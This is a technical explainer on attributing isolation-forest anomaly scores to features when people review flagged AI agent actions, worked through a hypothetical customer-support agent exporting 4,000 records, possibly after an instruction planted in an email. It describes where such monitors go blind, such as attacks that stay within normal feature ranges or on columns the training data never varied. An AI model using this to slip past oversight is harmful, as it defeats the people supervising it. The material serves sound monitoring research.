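# Feature attributions for anomaly scores in the human review of AI agent actions

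## Agent actions, anomaly scores and the reviewer's decision

An anomaly score measures how unusual a case is compared with a detector's training data. A feature attribution lists the case's recorded properties, or features, with each one's share of the score, so a reader can see which properties pushed it up. Security teams and auditors already work with such lists. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system that shows investigators the ten features that contributed most to the score of a suspected case of abuse, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) promises bank auditors "the dominant driver of each anomaly flag in plain terms". Such lists could also go to people who supervise AI agents, but whether they help would depend on what the agent does, what its log contains, how the detector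 calculates its score and what the supervisor has to decide.

### What an agent does and what its log holds

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. *TrajAD* (2026), a study of errors in agent runs, describes a repeating cycle in which the agent reasons about what to do next, carries out an action and then reads the result. An agent action is the action taken in one cycle. It may be a tool call (a request to an outside program, such as a customer database), a change to a file or a message to a customer. An agent might take a dozen actions to handle a single refund.

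Software around the agent writes these steps to a log. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, defines fields for a tool call's identifier, the arguments the agent passed and the result that came back. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and sorted log contents into five kinds: the context of the run, inputs and results, measurements such as timestamps and token counts, any reasoning the agent wrote out, and the permissions it held. Few operators can count on having all five. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector for agent runs, uses only each tool's input, its output and the order of the calls, because an operator may have no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. A network gateway can capture all three. Wang and colleagues warn that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence for the conclusions analysts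 want to draw.

In a hypothetical case, a retailer's customer-support agent, which normally looks up a handful of orders at a time, exports 4,000 customer records one afternoon to a storage address it has never used. The call is well formed and the agent has permission to make it. A thief may have planted an instruction in a customer's email to steal the records, or a manager may have ordered a move to a new storage provider that morning. The log entry for the tool call could look the same in both cases.

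A human reviewer decides whether the export goes ahead by approving the flagged action, blocking it or escalating it to someone else. *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the manual for LangChain, a library for building agents, describes how software can support this kind of review. The library pauses a tool call before it runs and displays the tool's name and arguments. The reviewer can approve the call, edit its arguments, reject it with a message to the agent or, if the tool was meant to ask a person something, answer in its place. Escalation is not a built-in option, so a team that wants it has to arrange it separately.

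Developers choose which calls pause for review, either by naming tools or by writing a rule, and the rule could be an anomaly score above some threshold. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends something close to this. It advises operators to collect two to four weeks of metrics to establish what is normal for each agent, send behavioural anomalies to human review and escalate security-relevant ones immediately. It also advises them to keep updating the baseline, weekly for an agent under active development. These updates can undo a reviewer's rejection in LangChain's library, which applies the pausing rule again when the agent resumes and runs the rejected call if the rule no longer matches. A team that retrained its detector between the pause and the reviewer's answer could therefore release an export that the reviewer had just blocked, unless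 it had stored the original score.

### From a log entry to a row of features

These detectors take rows of numbers, so a developer must first choose which numbers describe an action. The row for the export might look like this (all figures are invented).

| Feature | This export | The agent's past actions |
|---|---|---|
| Records read | 4,000 | nearly always under 60; the largest was 900 |
| Data sent, in kilobytes | 2,600 | nearly always under 40; the largest was 600 |
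| Destination never used before (1 = yes) | 1 | 1 in about 2% of actions |
| Hour of the day | 14 | 8 to 20 |
| Earlier tool calls in the session | 6 | 2 to 15 |

The first two columns largely repeat each other, since more records make a bigger file. Such overlap is common in logs and causes problems later, when an attribution method has to split the score between the two columns. The row also omits the manager's request, the owner of the new address and the text of the customer's email. An attribution can only divide the score among the five columns in the row, so the list won't show the decisive fact if the row doesn't include it.

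### How an isolation forest scores an action

Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou proposed the isolation forest in 2008. The method assumes that anomalies are few and different, so random cuts through the data should quickly separate them from everything else. Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, a survey that Ting co-wrote.

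The algorithm draws a random subsample of past actions, often 256 by default. It picks a feature at random, then a random split value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the subsample. Actions below the value go down one branch and the rest go down the other. The algorithm repeats this inside each branch until every action sits alone in a leaf. An isolation forest makes these random splits without labels, unlike the better-known random forest, which, as Cao and colleagues point out, chooses the feature and threshold that best separate labelled classes. To score a new action, the algorithm sends it down the finished tree and records the path length, h, which is the number of splits the action passes on the way to a leaf.

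Suppose the first split in one tree is on the hour of the day, at 11:30 a.m. The export goes down the later branch with about 150 past actions. The next split is on the number of records read. One past action in this branch read 900 records and the others read fewer than 60, so a split value drawn evenly between 0 and 900 has a better than nine-in-ten chance of being above 60. Any such value puts the export in a leaf with the 900-record action after only two splits. A routine lookup of three records would go to the side with the other actions and pass through many more splits before reaching a leaf. Another tree might split first on the hour and the session length and take longer to bring the export to a leaf, so the algorithm averages the path length over many trees. *AICCE* (2026), a compliance checker that includes an isolation forest, used the default of 100 trees.

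The average path length, E[h], then becomes a score between 0 and 1:

s = 2^(−E[h]/c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

Here n is the size of the subsample and H is the harmonic number, H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, which is roughly ln(i) + 0.577. The term c(n) is the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree with n entries. An isolation tree has the same structure, so c(n) is used as the expected path length for an unremarkable case. An action whose average depth equals c(n) scores exactly 0.5. For n = 256, c(n) is about 10.24, so an action with an average depth of 10 scores about 0.51, and one with an average depth of 4, which is plausible for the export, scores about 0.76. These scores are not probabilities, so 0.76 does not mean a 76% chance that something is wrong.

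Two implementation details affect attributions computed from such a score. First, implementations usually stop growing a tree before every past action sits alone, and they compensate by adding c(m) to the path length when m actions share a leaf. *Hybrid Isolation Forest* (2017) reproduces this adjustment from the original algorithm. *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI* (2020) gives c(2) as 1, so a leaf at depth 8 with two actions in it counts as depth 9. Second, one of the scoring functions in the Python library scikit-learn returns the negative of the original score, so lower means more unusual. If a developer computes attributions from this output without reversing its sign, the most suspicious features will have negative shares.

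The random splits also affect scores in ways a reviewer is unlikely to expect. Every split value lies inside the range of the subsample. If no past action read more than 900 records, an export of 4,000 records and one of 400,000 that match in every other column take the same path through every tree and get the same score. The new destination can raise the export's score only because about 2% of past actions also went to new addresses. If the agent had never used a new address during the training period, that column would contain only zeros and no split could use it. The new destination would then add nothing to the score, even though it is the most alarming thing about the export.

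### Two tests on agent data

Uddin and Hajira (2026), in *AegisUI*, tried an isolation forest on the output of agents that build user interfaces. Such an agent sends a payload, a structured description of buttons, forms and data displays, and a program on the user's side draws the screen from it. A payload can pass every format check and still be misleading. For example, a button labelled "View invoice" might have a hidden action that deletes an account. They found no public collection of these payloads, so they generated 4,000. They built 3,000 benign payloads from templates for five domains, including booking and e-commerce, then made 1,000 malicious ones by altering benign payloads in one of five ways, such as adding a password field to a checkout form or binding a display to an internal record of social security numbers.

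They then turned each payload into 18 features. Eight describe its structure (how many components it has, how deeply they nest), five its wording, three its links to data sources and two the timing of the session. One of the wording features counts harmless labels on risky actions, to catch the invoice trick. They trained three detectors on all or part of a set of 3,200 payloads. The first was the isolation forest, with 300 trees. The second was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild benign payloads and scores a new one by how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. The third was a random forest trained with the benign and malicious labels. The test set held 600 benign and 200 malicious payloads.

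| Detector | Training data | Attacks caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 600) | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | benign and malicious, no labels | 87 | 28 | 0.552 | 0.822 |
| Autoencoder | benign only | 147 | 39 | 0.762 | 0.863 |
| Random forest | benign and malicious, with labels | 148 | 3 | 0.843 | 0.952 |

F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign payload. The isolation forest came last on both and missed 113 of the 200 attacks. Its accuracy was 82.4%, only 7.4 points above what a detector would have reached by passing every payload.

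The comparison is somewhat unfair to the isolation forest. The method assumes that anomalies are rare, but a quarter of the training payloads were attacks, whereas the autoencoder learned from benign payloads alone. Uddin and Hajira instead stress that the isolation forest mainly catches payloads whose features fall outside the usual range, and an attack that relabels one or two buttons stays well within that range. Most of their features are totals or averages over a whole payload, so one bad button among twenty components barely changes them. Even the random forest had the most trouble with attacks of this kind. The data are synthetic, as Uddin and Hajira state, and describe screen layouts rather than tool calls, so the exact figures should not carry over to a case like the export.

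The method can look much better with cleaner training data. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) recorded whole runs of two multi-agent systems, a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, and described them with 16 features such as token counts, delays and the number of steps. Their isolation forest, which modelled normal runs and flagged departures from them, classified about 89% of runs correctly on both systems. XGBoost, a tree-based method that learns from labels, reached 98% and 95%. Anomalies made up over 60% of the runs, so labelling every run anomalous would have scored above 60%.

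I would not read too much into the 89% either.

The labelling rules counted any run in which an agent or tool worked more than once as an anomaly, and the features include counts of tools and steps, so the features nearly contained the label. (The paper's counts of normal and anomalous runs for the stock-market system add up to 4,725, but the stated total is 4,275, presumably a misprint.) The anomalies that XGBoost and the best one-class detector missed were mostly short runs that drifted off the intended path without repeating a step or raising an error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) argues more generally that detectors of this family catch failures that change the shape of a run, while an omission looks like ordinary text and tool use. Attributions don't help with such misses, because the reviewer never sees a list of them for an action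 that wasn't flagged.

### What a reviewer would want to know about the list

Suppose the export scores 0.76 and the system pauses the call. The reviewer sees the tool's name and arguments, along with a list that attributes most of the score to the number of records read, some to the new destination and almost none to the hour. Most such lists today consist of Shapley values, which average a feature's effect on the score over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. Even a sensible-looking list like this one could fail the reviewer in several ways, which people who argue about attributions often fail to distinguish.

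An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the detector reached its score. If the trees isolated the export mainly by the kilobytes sent, a list with the record count at the top is unfaithful, even if it looks reasonable.

A faithful list of attributions can still miss what is abnormal, because the fault may lie in the detector. A forest trained on data from a month with no new destinations cannot respond to one. A faithful attribution would then give the new address no share of the score, although any colleague of the agent's operator would have pointed to it first.

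The attribution list doesn't show whether the action was wrong, because the detector measures only how unusual an action is. An export by a thief and one by a manager could produce identical rows of feature values, which would get the same score and, from the same attribution method, the same list.

An explanation is usable if it makes the reviewer's decisions better, or faster without making them worse. Only an experiment with people can show whether feature attributions do this, and there seems to be no published experiment that tested them with reviewers of agent actions. Most of the evidence from human studies comes from fraud and security analysts, whose work partly resembles the reviewer's.

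A reviewer looking at a paused call can check almost none of this. The reviewer can quickly judge whether the list is plausible, meaning convincing to a person, but a plausible list may not be faithful. For example, "4,000 records, new destination" is very plausible, and it would be just as plausible if the detector had reached its score some other way.

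## How a score is divided among features

An attribution method calculates how much each column of the export's row contributed to its score. To test the record count, most methods treat it as unknown by replacing it with values from other actions (the background data) and averaging the results. They can't leave it blank because an isolation forest needs a value to choose a branch at each split on the number of records. If the export reaches a leaf after 4 splits on average, and the versions with replaced record counts take 8, then the real record count shortened the path by 4 splits.

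That figure would differ if the destination were unknown too, so a method also needs a rule for the order in which it reveals the features.

### The Shapley value

Suppose the row had only two features, the record count and the destination, and the expected depth (the average path length) took the following invented values.

| What is known about the export | Expected depth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
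| Record count | 7 |
| Destination | 8 |
| Both | 4 |

Revealing the record count first lowers the expected depth from 10 to 7, a change of −3. Revealing it after the destination lowers the depth from 8 to 4, a change of −4. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages the two changes and gives the record count −3.5. The destination changes the depth by −2 if it comes first and by −3 if it comes second, so its share is −2.5. The two shares add up to −6, the whole drop from 10 to 4.

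Both features have negative shares of the depth because they made the export look more unusual, and unusual actions take fewer splits to isolate. A feature that made the export look more ordinary, perhaps the hour, would have a positive share.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. It is the only rule that meets a short list of fairness conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable players must get equal shares, a player who never changes the result must get nothing, and the shares in two games added together must be the sums of the shares in each. Visser, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Outliers using Isolation Forest and Shapley Interactions*, apply it to isolation forests. For a row with d features, the share of feature i is

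φ(i) = Σ [ν(T ∪ {i}) − ν(T)] / (d · C(d − 1, |T|))

The sum runs over every group T of the other features, including the empty group. The term ν(T) is the expected output when only the features in T are known, and C(d − 1, |T|) is the number of groups of the same size as T. The formula averages the effect of feature i over all groups of one size, then averages over the d possible sizes. With two features, the only groups are the empty one and the other feature, and each has a weight of one half. The same rule can divide any numerical output. AgentSHAP uses it to divide an agent's answer among its tools, rather than to explain an anomaly score.

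The average hides something about the export. On its own the record count saves 3 splits and the destination saves 2, but together they save 6. The extra split comes from the combination, and the Shapley value hands half of it to each feature. Visser and colleagues would report it separately, as a Shapley interaction. They built two synthetic datasets to show why. In one, either of two features was enough to spot an outlier. In the other, each value was common by itself and only the pair was odd. Ordinary Shapley values gave the two features similar importance in both datasets, so a reader could not have told the cases apart. The interaction was negative in the first dataset, where the features duplicated each other, and positive in the second. (They rescaled their figures so that higher means more important. In splits, the export's interaction is −1.)

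The export's record count and file size duplicate each other in the same way. If either one alone lowered the expected depth from 10 to 7, and both together lowered it to 6.5, each would get a share of −1.75. If a developer deleted the file-size column and retrained the forest, the record count's share might change from −1.75 to −3, even though the agent had done nothing different.

### How TreeSHAP avoids trying every group

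The export's five features form 32 groups, all of which a computer could work through. The 18 features that Uddin and Hajira used for their payloads would form 262,144. TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for tree models without going through the groups one at a time. Seldon's *TreeSHAP*, a manual page for another explanation library, traces the algorithm to a 2020 paper by Scott Lundberg and colleagues.

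In the tree described above, the export reaches a leaf at depth 2 after a split on the hour and then one on the number of records. The first split sends 106 of the 256 past actions in the training data down the branch for earlier hours and 150 down the branch for later hours. Suppose the other routes through the tree take 9 splits on average. If the record count is known but the hour is not, the algorithm follows both branches of the first split and weights each by its share of those actions. The expected depth is 106/256 × 9 + 150/256 × 2, or about 4.9. Once the hour is also known, the expected depth falls to 2.

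Repeating this for every group would still be slow, but TreeSHAP can avoid it for two reasons. First, only the features on the path to a leaf affect how much weight reaches that leaf. A tree grown from 256 actions normally stops at depth 8, so at most eight features matter for any leaf, however many the row contains. Second, the Shapley formula weights a group only by its size. TreeSHAP can therefore walk down each tree once, keeping a running tally of the weight that groups of each size would send to the current node, and convert the tally into shares at the leaves. It then averages the shares over all the trees. Shapley's condition about adding games together allows this averaging because the forest's path length is itself an average over trees.

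This example used the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which takes its weights from counts stored in the tree. It needs no separate background data because the training actions serve as the background. The interventional version uses background actions that the developer supplies. For each one, it considers mixtures that take the known features from the export and the rest from the background action, and finds the leaf that each mixture reaches. For example, a mixture with the export's record count goes down the earlier branch if its hour comes from a 10 a.m. lookup, but reaches the leaf at depth 2 if its hour comes from a 3 p.m. lookup.

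The two versions can give different results because the counts at a node cover only the training actions that reached it. If the agent's larger exports mostly happen in the afternoon, a split on record count in the afternoon branch will send an unusually high share of actions to the side for large exports. The path-dependent version uses that share, while the interventional version takes record counts from the whole background set, regardless of the hour.

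The suggested background for the interventional version in SHAP, the most widely used library for these calculations, is 100 to 1,000 random cases, and the version's run time grows in proportion to their number. Since release 0.47, SHAP has by default used the interventional version when the developer passes in a background dataset and the path-dependent version otherwise, so a developer can switch methods by accident when adding or dropping that one argument. In shapiq, the library that Visser and colleagues used for interactions, the developer has to select the interventional mode explicitly.

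### What can stand in for an unknown value

There are four common choices of background data. The table shows what each would substitute for the export's 4,000 records.

| Background | Substitute for the record count | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | One chosen number, such as a typical 3 | The chosen number is neutral |
| Marginal | Record counts from randomly drawn past actions | Any count may go with the export's other values, even 3 records in a 2,600-kilobyte file |
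| Conditional | Record counts from past actions that match the export's known values | The log holds enough matching actions to estimate from |
| Counterfactual | The record count of a similar action that the detector would have passed | That action is the right one to compare the export with |

Interventional TreeSHAP uses marginal averages. Visser and colleagues describe the path-dependent version as imitating conditional averages, but the match is rough because it can condition only on the splits in a random tree. Even specialists have found the difference confusing. Contributors to a GitHub discussion noted that the original SHAP papers specified conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones.

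The conditional choice is hard to apply to anomalies. No past action of the agent read 4,000 records, so once the record count is known, nothing in the log matches the export, and any estimate of the file size that usually goes with that count must extrapolate. The marginal choice always has data to use, but only because it scores actions that could not have happened.

### Path length or final score?

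The shares so far are measured in splits, but the reviewer sees a score of 0.76. SHAP's documentation does not state whether its library divides the number of splits or the score for an isolation forest. It describes the default output as the raw output of the trees, "which varies by model", and warns that the total may not match the output of the model's own prediction function.

Visser and colleagues provide better evidence. They define a leaf's value as its depth plus the usual correction for the number of actions in it, so small values indicate outliers. They describe the library's TreeSHAP as working on values of this kind. Their chart of SHAP values for a set of glass samples starts from a base value of 13.56. An anomaly score cannot exceed 1, so the SHAP values in the chart must divide path length.

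This also follows from how TreeSHAP works. The algorithm combines results tree by tree. That works for the average path length but not for the score, because the score is a power of 2 with that average in the exponent.

The colours in a SHAP chart can mislead a reviewer. Positive contributions are red and negative ones are blue. When the chart divides path length, the features that made the action suspicious are blue, so a reviewer who takes red to mean danger will look at the wrong features. A developer can prevent this by reversing the signs before showing anyone the chart. A reviewer can check which quantity the chart divides by adding the shares to the base value. For the export, a total of 4 means path length, 0.76 means the original anomaly score, and −0.76 means scikit-learn's reversed version.

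Each feature's share, measured in splits, can also be converted into a factor that multiplies the score. With the constant of 10.24 for a subsample of 256, each split saved multiplies the score by 2^(1/10.24), or about 1.07. In the two-feature example, the expected depth of 10 corresponds to a score of 0.51. The record count's 3.5 splits multiply this by 1.27 and the destination's 2.5 splits multiply it by 1.18, which gives 0.76. A reviewer could read that the record count raised the score by 27% and the destination raised it by a further 18%. That seems easier to understand than a count of splits in trees the reviewer has never seen.

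A developer who wants shares that add up on the 0-to-1 scale can apply the Shapley formula to the scores instead. Converting the four expected depths to scores gives 0.508, 0.623, 0.582 and 0.763, and the shares are then 0.148 for the record count and 0.107 for the destination. (A full calculation would average the scores of the individual mixtures and give slightly different results.) The record count still has the larger share, but with more features the order could change, because a saved split raises the score more when the action is already close to the root.

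### Methods built for isolation forests

Some methods avoid the problem of unknown values by looking only at the path the action actually took. *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI* introduced one of these, in a version for whole datasets and a version for single cases called Local-DIFFI. For every split on the export's path through a tree, Local-DIFFI credits the split's feature with

1/h − 1/h_max

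where h is the length of the whole path in that tree and h_max is the depth limit, 8 for a subsample of 256. Short paths earn more credit. A path that runs all the way to the limit earns none, since the tree never managed to isolate the action. The method adds up each feature's credit over all the trees and divides by the number of splits that earned it, because the random choice of features may have favoured some over others.

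Suppose a forest has only two trees. In the first tree, the export passes one split on the hour and one on the record count, so h is 2 and each split adds 1/2 − 1/8 = 0.375 to its feature's total. In the second, it passes four splits on the session length and two on the hour, so h is 6 and each split adds 1/6 − 1/8, or about 0.042. Dividing each feature's total by its number of splits gives 0.375 for the record count, (0.375 + 0.042 + 0.042)/3 = 0.153 for the hour and 0.042 for the session length.

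In the short tree, the hour received a credit of 0.375 without helping to isolate the export. It divided the past actions into groups of 106 and 150 and left the export in the larger group, and the record count then isolated it. Local-DIFFI relies on other trees to dilute such undeserved credit, and a hundred trees should mostly do so. *Why Are You Weird?* (2021) proposes a method that corrects for it within each tree by giving more weight to a split if the node held many cases, if the split was uneven, and if the case being explained fell on the smaller side.

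Arcudi, Frizzo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing interpretability and generalizability in extended isolation forests*, use much the same idea in ExIFFI, which also works on forests with slanted splits. Cutting along one feature at a time can produce regions where plainly abnormal cases get low scores, so an extended isolation forest draws a random plane through the data instead. Each plane has a vector v of weights, one per feature, and a case goes to one side or the other according to the weighted sum of its values. No single feature is responsible for such a split, so ExIFFI shares the credit according to the weights:

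credit = (cases in the node / cases on the export's side) × |v|

If a plane with weights 0.8 and 0.6 divides 100 past actions and the export falls on the side with 10 of them, the two features get credits of 8 and 6. If it falls on the side with 90, they get 0.89 and 0.67. ExIFFI adds up each feature's credit over all nodes and trees, then divides by the total weight that the planes gave that feature. In an ordinary forest, each split gives all its weight to one feature. In the short tree above, the hour would get 256/150, or 1.7, and the record count would get 150/1, or 150. ExIFFI therefore gives the two features different credit within a single tree, while Local-DIFFI gives them the same.

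Slanted splits could also help when the destination column held only zeros during training, because an ordinary forest can't use such a column. A slanted plane usually gives the column some weight anyway, so a new address can move the export across the plane and receive part of the credit. This only works if the developer has put the columns on similar scales, because a change from 0 to 1 is negligible next to a record count in the thousands. Arcudi and colleagues propose a variant, EIF+, that can place planes beyond the range of the training data. When they trained detectors only on normal cases, EIF+ performed best on 6 of 11 real datasets.

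Decision Predicate Graphs explain the forest as a whole. Ceschin, Arrighi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest*, run every training case through every tree again and record the conditions it meets. They keep each condition's feature and direction, such as "records above the split", but drop the split value, because a random value rarely recurs in another tree. Each condition becomes a point in a graph. Arrows show how often one condition follows another, and the last condition on each path leads to a point marked "inlier" or "outlier". Paths to "outlier" get more weight because outliers are rare. Each condition is then scored from −1 to 1 by subtracting the weight of its arrow to "outlier" from the weight of its arrow to "inlier" and dividing by the total weight of its incoming arrows, so conditions that typically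 end in isolation score below zero.

Ceschin and colleagues tried this on 6,916 thyroid patients described by six measurements. A high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone scored −0.24, a high level of the hormone T3 scored −0.03, and the other ten conditions all had positive scores. The method was less complete on a synthetic dataset with one outlier, which they had made by altering four features. Three of those features had clearly negative scores, but the fourth's score was almost exactly zero. A reviewer cannot learn from a graph like this why the detector flagged the export. The person who maintains the detector might find it more useful, since a graph in which "new destination" never leads to "outlier" would reveal the gap before any export took place.

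### What each method returns and costs

| Method | Result for one flagged action | Do the figures add up? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | A positive or negative share per feature | Yes, with the base value | Low without background data, otherwise grows with its size |
| Shapley interactions | Shares for features and for pairs of features | Yes, with the base value | 15 figures to read for five features |
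| Local-DIFFI | An importance of zero or more per feature | No | Lowest |
| ExIFFI | An importance of zero or more per feature | No | Higher than DIFFI |
| Decision Predicate Graph | None, as it describes the whole forest | No | Memory grows with the number of trees and features |

The figures from Local-DIFFI and ExIFFI do not sum to a meaningful total, so a reviewer can use them to rank the features but cannot conclude, for example, that the record count accounts for half of the score. The figures are also never negative, so a reviewer cannot tell from them whether an ordinary feature lowered the score.

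In the DIFFI paper's tests, Local-DIFFI took 0.023 seconds per case on synthetic data and SHAP took 0.221. On the glass data the times were 0.019 and 0.109. The difference matters to a team that explains every action in a log, but a reviewer with one paused call would not notice it. Arcudi and colleagues also found DIFFI the fastest, and ExIFFI slowed markedly beyond 11,000 cases. Their comparison included KernelSHAP, which was too slow to fit on the chart. KernelSHAP works on any model and does not use the tree structure, so this result is not evidence that TreeSHAP is slow. They acknowledge that they ran no experiments with people, so their study does not show whether ExIFFI helps anyone understand a detector better.

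Speed is a poor reason to choose between these methods if they disagree about the features, as they did on the glass data. The DIFFI paper trained a forest on window glass and other types, then used the methods to explain its scores for headlamp glass. Chemistry suggests that barium and aluminium should distinguish headlamp glass. Local-DIFFI ranked those two highest for most samples, whereas SHAP ranked barium first and magnesium second, which the paper counted against SHAP. Visser and colleagues repeated the test with their own forest and measured how well each method identified barium and aluminium. Local-DIFFI scored 0.81, SHAP 0.84 and Shapley interactions 0.96, where 1 is perfect. But they also found that magnesium was highly important for headlamp glass. If the forest isolated those samples partly by their magnesium, a list with only barium and aluminium at the top is wrong about the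 forest, even though it matches the chemistry.

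## Does the attribution describe the detector?

An attribution is faithful if it accurately describes the detector's behavior on the action in question. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) starts from this definition and argues that it is incomplete, because nobody can check an attribution for accuracy before deciding what it claims. In the two-feature example, the record count's share of the export's path length was −3.5. This is true by construction if it means that the record count shortens the path by 3.5 splits on average over the two orders, but false if it means that an ordinary record count would have made the path 3.5 splits longer, since the path would have grown by 4 splits, from 4 to 8.

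Shapley values don't necessarily explain why the detector flagged an action just because they add up exactly to its output, although this is a common argument for them. TreeSHAP's shares do add up exactly if the output is the path length and the sum includes the base value, but other shares can have the same sum. The export's two shares have to add up to −6, and −3.5 and −2.5 do, but so do −1 and −5. Shapley's other conditions select one pair, but only once someone has supplied the expected depths, which depend on the background data.

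### The same export against another background

Suppose a developer replaces the background of past agent actions with the retailer's nightly batch jobs, which move hundreds or thousands of records to the company's own server. The attribution now compares the export with those jobs, but the forest is the same and the export still has a depth of 4.

| What is known about the export | Depth, past actions as background | Depth, nightly jobs as background |
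|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 8 |
| Record count | 7 | 8 |
| Destination | 8 | 4.5 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

With the nightly jobs as background, revealing the record count first changes nothing, and revealing it second lowers the depth from 4.5 to 4. Its share is the average of 0 and −0.5, or −0.25. The destination lowers the depth by 3.5 if it comes first and by 4 if it comes second, so its share is −3.75. (These depths fit the earlier ones only if the destination column holds more than a yes or no, such as a count of how often the agent has used the address.)

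The record count's attribution has shrunk from −3.5 to −0.25 and the destination's has grown from −2.5 to −3.75, so the destination is now the leading feature. Both lists add up exactly. The record count raises the score by 27% according to the first list and by less than 2% according to the second.

Both lists are correct. The first explains why the export looks more unusual than a routine lookup, and the second explains why it looks more unusual than a nightly job. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the background as part of the quantity that SHAP computes, rather than as a detail of the approximation. A reviewer who doesn't know the background can't tell which comparison the list explains.

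Lenders in the United States face a similar choice, because they must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from Wells Fargo researchers that computes Shapley values against an approved reference profile. The researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, since the lender has to explain why it rejected the application instead of approving it. The equivalent for the export would be an action that scored just below the level at which the system pauses a call.

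Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data, but its attributions still depend on how the trees are built. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents two decision trees that give the same output for every input, yet path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks their features differently. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) presents a similar pair, in which one feature has a positive attribution in one tree and a negative attribution in the other.

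The order of the splits can cause this. Suppose half of all actions happen in the afternoon, but 90% of large exports do. When an action is known to be a large export but its hour is unknown, a tree that splits on the record count first sends 90% of the weight to its afternoon branch, while a tree with the same two splits in the opposite order sends 50%. The interventional version depends only on the detector's outputs and the chosen background, so it gave the same shares for both of Filom and colleagues' trees. It is therefore better for describing a detector, as long as the developer tells the reviewer what the background was.

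### Joint effects and impossible rows

The export's record count and destination together save only one extra split, so dividing that joint effect equally hardly matters. But Shanklin and colleagues describe a case in which the same rule hides the most useful facts. In a hypothetical credit model, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives each half of the pair 2 points, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the pair would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the record of credit use was a clerical error, an applicant reading the notice would have no reason to check it.

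Columns that duplicate each other create a different problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions for whole groups. For the export, a developer could treat the record count and the file size as one feature, the amount of data. Their two shares of −1.75 in the earlier example would combine into one share of −3.5, and the reviewer would see one strong reason instead of two weak ones.

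When columns overlap, the interventional version also distorts the shares by scoring impossible rows, such as one with 3 records in a 2,600-kilobyte file. The file size alone may keep such a row's path short, so the substitution can make the record count look less important than it is.

Conditional averages avoid impossible rows, but they can credit a feature the detector never used. A file of 2,600 kilobytes implies many records, so conditional averaging would give file size a share of the score even if no tree in the forest split on it. Filom and colleagues describe marginal shares as true to the model and conditional shares as true to the data. A reviewer who wants to know what the detector responded to therefore needs marginal shares, even though calculating them involves impossible rows.

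### A different random seed

Retraining an isolation forest on the same actions with a different random seed produces a different forest. No published study seems to have measured how much this changes the attributions. The closest evidence comes from models trained with labels.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) retrained models with new seeds and found unstable rankings of feature importance in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example of a credit model with two strongly correlated features, income and debt-to-income ratio, each could rank first in roughly half of 20 retrainings. They also proved that when features are collinear, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete (with no ties). The core of the proof is that if two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, any fixed ranking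 of the pair is wrong for one of the models. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

Caraker and colleagues' rankings cover a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, not a single case. The size of the problem depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting builds each tree to correct the previous ones, so whichever correlated feature is used first tends to stay ranked above the others. Random forests build their trees independently, and Caraker and colleagues estimate that the imbalance shrinks with the square root of the number of trees. Isolation trees are also independent, so the same should hold for them.

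In the export example, the record count leads the destination by an average of 1 split per tree. For a rough calculation, suppose this lead has a standard deviation of 5 splits across trees. With 100 trees, the average lead has a standard error of 0.5, so about one retrained forest in 44 would put the destination ahead of the record count. With 25 trees, about one in six would. If the record count and file size have equal expected shares, adding trees does not help to rank them, because either is equally likely to come out ahead in a forest of any size.

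Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting features that remain level as ties. With an isolation forest, the developer can just grow one larger forest, because averaging the TreeSHAP shares of 25 forests of 100 trees is the same calculation as explaining one forest of 2,500 trees.

Attributions can also vary when the model stays fixed. Hwang and colleagues explained the same cases five times with the same trained model, drawing a new background of 100 cases each time. For a neural network on one credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs.

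These figures come from Kernel SHAP, which may test only a random sample of the possible feature groups. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) reran it 20 times on one case, measured the overlap of the selected features at 0.74 out of 1, and attributed most of the instability to this sampling. TreeSHAP doesn't sample groups, so its shares should vary less, but they will still vary somewhat if a team draws a new random background for every alert.

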